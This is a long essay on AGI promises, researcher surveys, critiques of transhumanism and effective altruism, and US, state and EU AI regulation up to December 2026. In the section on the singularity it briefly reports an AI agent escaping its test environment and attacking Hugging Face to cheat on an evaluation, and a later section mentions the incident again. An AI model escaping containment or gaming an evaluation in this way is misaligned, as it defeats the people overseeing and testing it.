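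| Amodei | Powerful AI | Possibly 2026 | Partly met: AI has proved famous open conjectures but fails most projects in the Remote Labor Index |
| Altman | AI that has novel insights | 2026 | Met, at least in mathematics |
| Altman | Robots that do real-world tasks | 2027 | Not yet due |
| Hassabis | AGI begins to arrive | 2030 | Not yet due |
| Amodei | 50 to 100 years of progress in biology | 5 to 10 years after powerful AI | Not yet due |
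| Andreessen | 50 billion people | None | Impossible to check |

### Whether the promises can fail

Belsunces Gonçalves calls the excitement about AGI "deep hype". Hype about an ordinary product fades when people try the product and are disappointed. Deep hype lasts longer because its promises concern a distant future and are "nearly impossible to verify in the present", so investors keep investing. He lists nine kinds of uncertainty that help sustain it, including what AGI means, when it will come, how it will make money and who will govern it. Because the goal is so vague, a company can change what it promises without admitting failure.

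This fits the claims about the galaxy and the 50 billion people, but not Altman's forecast for 2026, which could easily have failed. In October 2026 OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a problem about waves that mathematicians had posed in 1991. Belsunces Gonçalves called AGI "almost entirely speculative" a year earlier, a judgement that is now out of date. He also writes that shifting forecasts often reflect funding cycles, but he does not compare the forecasts with the funding, and some well-known forecasts have hardly shifted. Kurzweil has predicted human-level AI for 2029 since at least 2005, and in both 2011 and 2023 Shane Legg gave even odds of AGI by 2028.

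The word "singularity" is a better example of a promise that cannot be proven wrong. In July 2026 an agent running on two OpenAI models escaped its test environment and attacked the AI platform Hugging Face to cheat on an evaluation. A few days later Altman said on a podcast, "We are now, like, in the singularity." *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) quotes the analyst Brian Jackson, who disagreed because the agent was still pursuing a task that people had set and OpenAI could still shut it down. Kurzweil used the word for an unmistakable break with the past, but Altman uses it for a gradual change that starts while daily life seems normal, so he can count any new ability as confirmation.

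Oldenburg and Papyshev find a related fault in all sides. They compare Andreessen's manifesto with a 2025 statement by Yudkowsky's institute (MIRI) and the research philosophy of Gebru's institute (DAIR), and call all three deterministic. Unless people intervene, MIRI expects extinction and DAIR expects technology to entrench inequality. Andreessen expects free markets to bring prosperity as long as people don't intervene. "Deterministic" is the wrong word for most of this, because the predicted outcomes depend on what people choose to do. DAIR even counts refusing to build a harmful system as a success. Oldenburg and Papyshev's claim that each group presents its own remedy as the only one is more persuasive. They chose one text per group, so they cannot show how many people agree with it, and they say they do not know how such ideas reach policymakers.

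### What researchers expect

The largest older survey comes from AI Impacts, a forecasting group with roots in the Rationalist community. In October 2023 it surveyed people who had recently published at six leading AI venues, and 2,778 responded, about 15% of those contacted. The median respondent estimated a 50% chance that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2047. When the question asked about every occupation instead of every task, the date was 2116. An occupation is a collection of tasks, so the 69-year gap comes largely from the wording, and neither date is very reliable.

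AI Impacts also asked how good or bad such machines would be for humanity in the long run. About 68% of respondents thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones, but the median respondent put the chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction at 5%. Fear of catastrophe therefore extended beyond a few Rationalists. However, people who worry about AI may have been more willing to answer, and the survey is now three years old.

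A survey of more than 4,000 AI researchers, published in 2025 by a team at University College London, found that 54% thought AI had more benefits than risks, compared with 13% of the British public. The same year, the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society, reported answers from 475 people. About 76% thought that scaling up current methods was unlikely to produce AGI. Critics often cite this figure, but it is less informative now because companies have since changed their methods and their systems have improved greatly. Another answer is more relevant to the critics' argument. Given a choice, 77% preferred to aim for AI systems with an acceptable balance of risk and benefit, while 23% preferred to pursue AGI directly.

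Anthropic compared its staff with the American public in *The AI expectations gap* (October 2026). Of the staff who responded, 91% expected AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39% of US adults. The two groups largely agreed about what AI could already do, so they differed mainly in their forecasts. The staff know more about the next models than the public does. They also chose to work for a company founded on such expectations, and many will profit if investors share them.

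These answers show that optimism is common among researchers and that very high expectations are normal inside at least one laboratory, but not how many researchers are transhumanists. Someone who expects AI to make a Nobel-level discovery may hope for a malaria vaccine and have no wish to live for 500 years. AI Impacts gave "rapid growth in human flourishing" as an example of an extremely good outcome, a phrase that could cover cheap medicine or uploaded minds. To find out what researchers hope for, a survey would have to ask whether they want radically longer lives, digital minds or a machine successor, and whether such hopes affected their choice of job. Until one does, evidence about transhumanist values comes mainly from prominent people, who are not a random sample.

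### Becker and his reviewers

The science journalist Adam Becker, who trained as an astrophysicist, interviewed many of those prominent people for *More Everything Forever* (2025). He thinks they share an "ideology of technological salvation", in which technology will take care of everything else if people just align AI and avoid the apocalypse. *The Same Old Fantasies Behind AI and New Technology* (Farrell, 2025), a political scientist's favourable review of the book, compares them to the alchemists whom the emperor Rudolf II paid to look for the Philosopher's Stone. Becker argues that people who accept physical limits can see their political choices more clearly. He writes that most of humanity's greatest problems are social, and that people have to solve them because technology can't.

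The Vatican published a religious version of this criticism, *Antiqua et Nova*, in January 2025. *Antiqua et Nova* objects to defining intelligence by the tasks a mind can perform, because human intelligence belongs to a body and develops through relationships. It also warns that people who look to AI for what they once sought in God are making an idol, and that humanity ends up worshipping itself and "enslaved to its own work". Unlike Torres, the Vatican does not object to religious hope, but it thinks these people have misplaced theirs. The warning about idolatry will persuade only believers, but the point about intelligence does not require faith.

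Milan Ćirković, a Belgrade astronomer who writes about existential risk, defends transhumanism. In *The penalty of Adams*, Ćirković (2026) accuses Becker of contradicting himself by calling superintelligence a fantasy while demanding strict regulation of the companies trying to build it. He compares this to buying insurance against vampires. But the two positions are consistent, as Farrell's example shows. Rudolf wasted his realm's money on the Philosopher's Stone even though it did not exist, and a company can likewise pollute, exploit workers or gain too much power while pursuing something impossible. A stronger objection to Becker is that superintelligence looks much less like a fantasy than it did when he wrote.

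Ćirković's argument about space is stronger. Becker argues that even if an asteroid like the one that killed the dinosaurs hit Earth, people would be worse off on the Mars base Musk wants than on Earth, because everyone on the base would die without supplies. Ćirković replies that any settlement would depend on Earth at first but could become self-sufficient later. This fairly answers the claim that people can never live elsewhere, though he offers little support for his view that self-sufficiency is almost certain. He also argues that social solutions are technology too, quoting the novelist Ursula Le Guin's definition of technology as "the active human interface with the material world". Becker could accept this definition and still argue that the world needs better laws more than better chips.

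Much of the review is abuse. Ćirković calls the book a pamphlet and attributes its proposals to radical socialism, which does not show that they are wrong. He also dismisses the fear that AI will exterminate people as "unsupported nonsense", although he considers the study of existential risk essential. He is a transhumanist who studies extinction, so his rejection of the doomers' main claim counts against treating these beliefs as a single ideology.

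James Pethokoukis of the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, makes a calmer case for growth in *The Conservative Futurist* (2023). He argues that American productivity growth slowed after the early 1970s partly because the country spent less on research, regulated too much and became pessimistic about the future. His term for people who welcome technological change, "Up Wing", comes from FM-2030, a futurist who wanted to replace the political categories of left and right. Becker's complaint about immortality in space hardly applies to this argument, since a person can want nuclear power and faster drug approval without wanting to live forever. But a general case for growth does not show that a particular company should build superintelligence.

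### Belief and profit

Farrell suggests that the beliefs may have mattered economically even if they are false. The sociologist Max Weber argued that Calvinists' fear of damnation made them work and save, which helped create the capital for the modern economy. Hopes of eternal life may similarly have persuaded people to pay for AI models that otherwise looked unaffordable, though Farrell is not sure. Weber also thought capitalism, once established, no longer needed the religion, and this fits the history of OpenAI quite well.

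OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit with no product. People who wanted only money would hardly have chosen a structure that could not pay them profits. But even then, idealism was also useful for recruiting. In a January 2016 email to Musk, OpenAI's chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, wrote that sharing all its research was the right strategy for the time being "for recruitment purposes", but that it could share less as it came closer to building AI.

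In 2019 OpenAI set up a company that could take investment, because training large models cost more than donors would give. It capped the first investors' returns at 100 times their money and warned them that it might be hard to know "what role money will play in a post-AGI world". A company that cared only about profit would not normally give investors that warning, though the cap was high enough to attract nearly anyone.

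The nonprofit's board still had the power to put its mission first, and in November 2023 it dismissed Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, which had invested billions, and Altman returned within five days. Many employees were loyal to him or believed in the work, but they were also waiting to sell shares at a price that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion. In October 2025 OpenAI removed the cap on returns. By then it had arranged to raise up to $40 billion in one funding round, which Belsunces Gonçalves calls the largest by any private technology start-up.

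Some of OpenAI's conduct in 2026 is harder to explain by profit alone. The company shelved GPT-6.1 Astra and paused its most advanced training while rivals continued. In November Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed that laboratories agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and said they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control. Their fear may well be sincere, but an unreliable model is also bad for business, and limits that bind every laboratory disadvantage the leaders less than stopping alone. A long and expensive pause that OpenAI kept to after its competitors refused to join would be stronger evidence of sincerity.

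Amodei wrote in 2024 that the basic development of AI seemed inevitable and was "fundamentally driven by powerful market forces". If so, his beliefs help explain how Anthropic behaves but not why anyone is building AGI at all. The view is convenient for him because Anthropic is now one of the largest of those market forces.

The two motives call for different kinds of regulation. A fine deters a company that wants profit, but a founder who expects AGI to end death might accept almost any fine. In 2015, a government that wanted to stop OpenAI would have had to persuade a few believers. Today the leading laboratories need tens of billions of dollars from investors, most of whom do not share that belief and would care about a fine.

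## The dispute inside government, 2025 to December 2026

Donald Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI on 20 January 2025, the day he returned to office. Three days later he signed his own, which made American dominance in AI the aim of federal policy. Trump did not distinguish between the harms that AI safety and AI ethics researchers had been arguing over, and he ended both the duty to report on very large models and Biden's instructions on hiring, housing and public benefits.

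In February 2025 Vice-President JD Vance spoke in Paris at a successor to the Bletchley summit. The French hosts had replaced "safety" in the summit's title with "action". "The AI future is not going to be won by hand-wringing about safety," Vance said. He added that when a large established company asks for safety rules, officials should ask whether the rules would benefit the public or the company. Neither the United States nor Britain signed the summit's declaration, which called for AI to be inclusive and sustainable as well as safe.

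Trump's allies then tried to keep the states from writing their own AI rules. House Republicans passed a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws, but on 1 July 2025 senators voted 99 to 1 to remove it. In December Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. His example of a bad law was Colorado's ban on algorithmic discrimination, which he thought might force AI models to give false answers, a concern unrelated to human extinction.

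### Sacks's accusation against Anthropic

In October 2025 Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, published an essay about his fear of the systems he was helping to build. David Sacks, a venture capitalist and the White House's adviser on AI, replied on X that Anthropic was running "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering", meaning that it was using fear to get rules written to suit itself. He said the company was mainly responsible for a rush of state regulation that was damaging start-ups.

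Amodei replied a week later that Anthropic had praised Trump's AI plan and would prefer one national standard, but had supported SB 53, California's new law on catastrophic risk, because Congress had not acted. He added that the law exempts companies with annual revenue below $500 million from its main duties, which is a good answer about start-ups. Anthropic might still have gained a little, because it already published the kind of safety framework that SB 53 requires, so it had less to change than a company without one. But OpenAI and Google published frameworks too, so the law can't have helped Anthropic much against its main rivals.

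*AI Villains and the Trump Administration* (2026), by the watchdog group Revolving Door Project, describes Sacks as an investor with extensive AI and cryptocurrency holdings who steered policy to the industry's benefit. The White House had given him ethics waivers, and he denied any conflict of interest.

The industry also spent money on elections. In August 2025 Andreessen's firm and OpenAI's Greg Brockman helped launch Leading the Future, a political fund with more than $100 million to support candidates who favour light regulation. The first opponent it announced was Alex Bores, a New York assemblyman who had sponsored the RAISE Act, a state bill on catastrophic risk. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to a rival group, Public First Action. Effective altruist donors had gained much of their influence in Washington by arriving early, and they no longer had that advantage.

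### One charge, opposite aims

Sacks and the left-wing critics describe much the same network of effective altruists, and both point to Moskovitz's grants and his foundation's ties to Anthropic. They disagree about the network's effect on AI companies. The left-wing critics say it keeps Congress busy with distant dangers while companies escape rules on present ones. Sacks, quoted in *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman* (Scribner, 2026), describes a "Doomer Industrial Complex" that pushes for tougher regulation and could handicap the United States against other countries.

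The two sides also disagree about what sort of people effective altruists are. Gebru and Torres connect the movement to eugenics and libertarian futurism, while Trump's supporters attack it as left-wing. *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* (Forlini, 2026) cites a 2024 survey which found that 70% of the movement's members lean left. The survey also found that members are highly educated and have an average age of 32, which helps both sides call them an out-of-touch elite.

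In early 2026 the Trump administration used the effective altruism label in a dispute that had little to do with human extinction. Anthropic refused to let the Defense Department use its model Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth accused effective altruism of "sanctimonious rhetoric" meant to "strong arm the United States military into submission". Campaigners who have never heard of longtermism object to both uses, and AI ethics researchers had been warning about surveillance for years. Officials can avoid arguing about a limit on AI by dismissing it as effective altruism.

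### Jacob Coxon's resignation

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old who had spent three years training models at OpenAI and Anthropic, announced in seven posts on X that he had resigned. *I Agree With Jacob*, by the technology blogger paddo (2026), quotes him as writing, "Neither company is acting responsibly." Coxon accused both of racing straight to a superintelligence that could improve itself. The thread had 169 million views within five days, 28 times as many as the safety researcher Jan Leike got when he left OpenAI in 2024. Gizmodo's *AI Doomlord Jacob Coxon's Media Tour Has Begun* describes the reaction in Congress as "a freakout on Capitol Hill".

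Coxon made a narrower case in an interview the next day, telling Mills (2026) in *Scoop* that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to keep up with competitors. He expected it to happen, because "if you're under pressure to race, you have to cut corners", and he thought that what sometimes seemed excessive paranoia about OpenAI and China helped people justify pressing on. He had left Anthropic after four months, two months before any of his shares would have vested, so he had nothing to gain from making the company look powerful, though he still owned shares in OpenAI.

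Coxon's former colleagues mostly agreed with him. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was correct and that the company had no plan yet. Amodei said, "I agree with Jacob much more than I disagree with him." He then published a plan to keep building AI.

In *Jacob Coxon and the Effective-Altruism Media-Hacking Playbook* (2026), Ben Goertzel argues that the press missed the real story, which is that Coxon was a committed doomer before he entered the industry and chose his moment with the help of an organised movement. In 2021 Coxon was a fellow at Newspeak House, a London college for people who want to change politics, which has reportedly taken money from effective altruist funds. In 2022 he received $20,159 from a scholarship programme of Moskovitz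 and Tuna's foundation, according to the Capital Research Center, a conservative group that investigates charities. Goertzel concedes that the exact figure is "online gossip" and that Coxon's fear seems heartfelt. He also notes that 80,000 Hours had for years advised talented people to join the leading laboratories and change them from within.

If these details are right, they correct the popular story of an engineer who took fright at his own work, but they don't show that anyone organised the publicity. Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher, gives a simpler explanation in *One resignation turned the embers of AI fear into a wildfire* (Lambert, 2026). He thinks Coxon was "totally unaware of what was going to come", and that the year's events, including the attack on Hugging Face by an agent running on OpenAI models, had already made the public anxious. The comparison with Leike supports this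 explanation. Leike was much better known and had also warned about safety, yet his posts got only about six million views. A well-practised media operation should have been able to draw more attention to them.

Goertzel is an odd ally for the left-wing critics. He is a cosmist who still wants to build AGI, and Gebru and Torres say he belongs to the movement he now warns the public about.

### "Americanism, not effective altruism"

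By mid-September Altman, Hassabis and Musk had joined Amodei in calling for slower AI development. On 14 September Trump discussed the subject with Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chip maker Nvidia. "The AI will not be taking over the rest of the world," Trump said. "The whole thing is a hoax." On social media he compared fears of AI to the investigation of his links with Russia and to his own impeachments.

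The Defense Department posted "Americanism, not effective altruism" on X, four years after effective accelerationists began as anonymous posters mocking effective altruism. Emil Michael, the department's under secretary for research, told Fox News that the push for AI safety came from a "deep-rooted ideology that is pretty dystopian". In *The All-In-ification of Trump's AI agenda*, Basu (2026) connects the president's "accelerationist AI doctrine" with the investors around *All-In*, a podcast Sacks co-hosts.

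That month a Trump political adviser from outside the White House circulated a memo there about effective altruism. Curi and Caputo obtained the memo for Axios and reported on it in *Scoop* (2026). The adviser accused the movement of having "built the AI-doom pipeline" and of putting "shrimp over families" and "future hypothetical people over the living". Torres had made the complaint about future people in 2021, for quite different reasons. The adviser also named Dario and Daniela Amodei among the people who built the movement's network. Many of Anthropic's early staff and funders did come from the movement, but Ord and MacAskill founded it.

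Anthropic's leaders reject the effective altruist label. Daniela Amodei told *Wired* in 2025, "I don't identify with that terminology." Amanda Askell, a philosopher who helps write the principles Anthropic trains Claude on, called effective altruism "not a theme of the organization". Dario Amodei has said he is not a member of the movement. They may be describing their present views accurately, but the company's origins are documented, and the movement could influence the company even if its leaders are not members.

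In November the *New York Times* also reported that Amodei, as a student at Princeton in 2007, had spoken enthusiastically to a friend about Kurzweil's *The Singularity Is Near*. In *The Overton Window Shifts Toward TESCREAL*, Torres (2026) counts the profile as evidence that Amodei is a TESCREAList. Admiration for a book nineteen years ago is weak evidence by itself, since the same book helped convert Torres, who later rejected its ideas.

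The attacks also came from outside Trump's side. Curi and Caputo quote a Democratic donor, who had invested in an AI company, calling the movement's beliefs crazy and dangerous and its statements on AI safety "bullshit".

Forlini interprets the campaign as an attempt to discredit public anxiety before it leads to legislation. If so, it did not work quickly, since 63% of Americans in a recent *Politico* poll thought AI posed at least a moderate risk of destroying humanity. Trump softened his tone in early November, telling reporters "I don't mind guardrails" as long as they did not leave the country far behind China, according to Reuters. Two weeks later he told foreign leaders that the United States opposed "any form of robust regulation", Bloomberg reported.

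### The White House Accord

On 29 September, two weeks after he called the danger a hoax, Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with AI companies. Its commitments are voluntary. In an executive order the same day, he told federal agencies to call all AI "Super Intelligence", though the law firm Arnold & Porter explained in November that the order leaves the legal definition of AI unchanged.

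Bostrom and Yudkowsky had used "superintelligence" for machines far beyond any human mind. An agency that buys software to sort benefit claims would now have to call it Super Intelligence too. This is a very clear example of the grand language that critics say hides ordinary systems. The change doesn't help safety researchers either, because they need a separate word for the machines they fear.

On 3 December the White House announced that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the month. Reuters reported that minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due on 31 January 2027. The companies will therefore choose their auditors before the standards are settled. The 2023 pause letter called for outside audits, and Gebru's side has also long wanted outsiders to examine AI systems. But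 an auditor with no legal powers depends on what the company is willing to show, and nobody has yet said whether these auditors will look for discrimination as well as dangerous abilities.

### What the critics of AGI made of it

In 2025 the AI Now Institute described AGI as "the argument to end all other arguments". Its promised benefits are so large and so vague that they can justify nearly any present harm. AI Now's example is Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, who dismissed the climate harm from data centres because he doubted that people would ever cooperate well enough to solve climate change and thought AI had a better chance. Schmidt doesn't explain how AI would solve the problem, whereas earlier promises of a technical fix at least had to include some account of how the technology would work. Even if AI designed a perfect power station, people would still have to pay for it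 and agree where to put it.

AI Now compares the race for AGI to the Strategic Computing Initiative of the 1980s, on which the Reagan administration spent a billion dollars, partly out of fear of Japan. The programme did not meet its own goals. The comparison looks weaker since AI began proving famous conjectures, but even the arrival of AGI would not make Schmidt's reasoning any better.

Its researchers also hold that people who warn of extinction have done as much as anyone to speed up the industry, by making AI look all-powerful and by encouraging an arms race with China. The events of 2026 only partly bear this out. Trump's officials do argue that the United States must not fall behind China, but they also deny that AI could take over, so the argument evidently works without any fear of extinction. Warnings can also harm a company. Curi and Caputo report that the White House's hostility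 worried investors as Anthropic prepared to sell shares to the public.

In *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI* (Loi, Müller and Spielkamp 2025), AlgorithmWatch, a research and campaign group based in Berlin and Zurich, takes long-term risks seriously but rejects AGI as the sole focus. It accepts that future people matter and that charity should follow evidence. It objects to treating AGI as inevitable, because policymakers then plan for it instead of deciding whether they want it. It also objects to longtermist calculations, because rights and dignity cannot be counted in them and so are always outweighed.

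Loi and colleagues' most useful point is that longtermists give less attention to dangers that are harder to model. Violations of human rights can weaken democracy, and a weak democracy may be unable to cooperate with others against a threat to everyone. Loi and colleagues think that this route to disaster is about as plausible as a machine with the wrong goals, but that longtermists give it much less attention because it has more steps. They admit that showing how common this bias is would take empirical research. Longtermists could accept this argument in full and fund work on democracy for the sake of the far future.

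Two of their other claims have not held up well. They wrote that longtermism and effective altruism fit well with the politics of the current American administration, but a year later that administration was denouncing effective altruism by name. They also wrote that extinction is a convenient worry for companies because it does not threaten their business. But investors and executives have put more than $100 million into Leading the Future, which suggests they expected safety laws to cost them money.

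Nathalie Maréchal, a technology policy researcher, is much more alarmed. She published *What Policymakers and the Public Need to Know* (Maréchal, 2026) on 17 September, the same week as the Pentagon's post. Until 2025 she thought these beliefs were too strange to argue against. She changed her mind because, she says, "the kooks are now in power" and are dismantling the institutions that keep everyone else safe. She calls their outlook technofascism and divides it into an AI cult and the Dark Enlightenment, an anti-democratic movement that wants someone more like a chief executive to run the state.

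Elon Musk is Maréchal's best example. He helped shut down much of America's foreign aid in 2025, and his company SpaceX, now worth more than $2 trillion, told investors that AGI was close. Someone with that much money and access can act on his beliefs without persuading many voters. Maréchal is less convincing when she treats the believers as a single cult in power. In September 2026 the people in power were attacking effective altruists, whose movement is one of the seven TESCREAL ideologies, to protect companies run by other believers. She also describes AGI as sentient, omniscient and omnipotent, though OpenAI's definition requires none of these.

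She reports that colleagues in civil society find the acronym off-putting, and she is happy to use other terms, but Torres is keeping it. In November, after Democrats made large gains in the midterm elections, Torres announced plans for an "anti-TESCREAL institute", as yet unnamed, and asked readers for funding. Torres hopes that young progressives entering Congress will listen to it. This is ordinary for a campaigner, and it is also how effective altruists gained influence in Washington, which makes it harder to object to the effective altruists' methods as such.

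### Which harms gained binding law

California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed SB 53 in September 2025, a year after he vetoed SB 1047. New York and Illinois followed with similar laws. The table's descriptions of duties come mainly from *The Paypers* and the law firm Morrison Foerster for the states, and from the European Commission and the *National Law Review* for the EU. The federal Take It Down Act, which Trump signed in May 2025, belongs beside these laws because it deals with the kind of abuse Kamala Harris had described in London.

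| Law | Harm | Main duty | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Catastrophe | Large developers publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents within 15 days; protection for whistleblowers | In force since January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | Catastrophe | Developers with revenue above $500 million publish frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
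| Illinois SB 315 | Catastrophe | Similar duties, plus yearly independent audits | Takes effect at the start of 2027; audits begin in 2028 |
| US Take It Down Act | Sexual images published without consent, including AI fakes | Criminal penalties; platforms remove images within 48 hours of a request | In force |
| EU ban on nudification apps | Fake nude images and AI-generated child sexual abuse material | Ban | Applies since 2 December 2026 |
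| EU duties for high-risk systems | Discrimination and other harms in hiring, credit, policing and elsewhere | Checks on data, human oversight, records | Delayed to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 |

Concern about catastrophic risk influenced American state laws more than the critics would like, though these laws are modest. California's SB 53 requires a company to publish how it manages catastrophic risk but sets no limit on how much risk is acceptable. New York's fines reach $1 million for a first violation, which is small for a company with revenue above $500 million.

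Among efforts to address present harms, those against sexual images made the clearest gains, because almost nobody defends a business that makes fake nude images of women and children without their consent. Rules against discrimination are harder to pass because thousands of ordinary employers, banks and landlords use the software they cover and would have to pay for the checks. That cost explains why California's AB 2930 failed in 2024 and why Trump attacked Colorado's law, so the debate over extinction risk isn't needed to explain either.

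The European delay is the best test, because the EU had already passed the rules on discrimination. Under the AI Act, most of the duties for high-risk systems were due to begin in August 2026. When the European Commission proposed the delay in November 2025, it said that the technical standards showing companies how to comply were late and that many governments had not appointed authorities to enforce the rules. The Commission also wanted to cut costs and make European companies more competitive, but it did not mention extinction.

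In July 2025 the heads of more than forty European companies, including Airbus and the French AI developer Mistral, called for a two-year pause in the duties for both high-risk systems and general-purpose models. The duties for general-purpose models still began on schedule that August, so a company training a very powerful model in Europe has to assess the risk of catastrophe. A company selling software that ranks job applicants, which counts as a high-risk system, has until December 2027 to comply.

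This looks like the outcome critics of longtermism predicted, and warnings about extinction could have contributed indirectly. The Commission's AI Office spent much of 2025 on a code of practice for general-purpose models, then missed its February 2026 deadline for guidance on which systems count as high-risk. Staff who worked on the code could not also work on the guidance. But no official has blamed the delay on work on the code, and the standards the Commission was waiting for came from European standards bodies, which had no part in writing the code.
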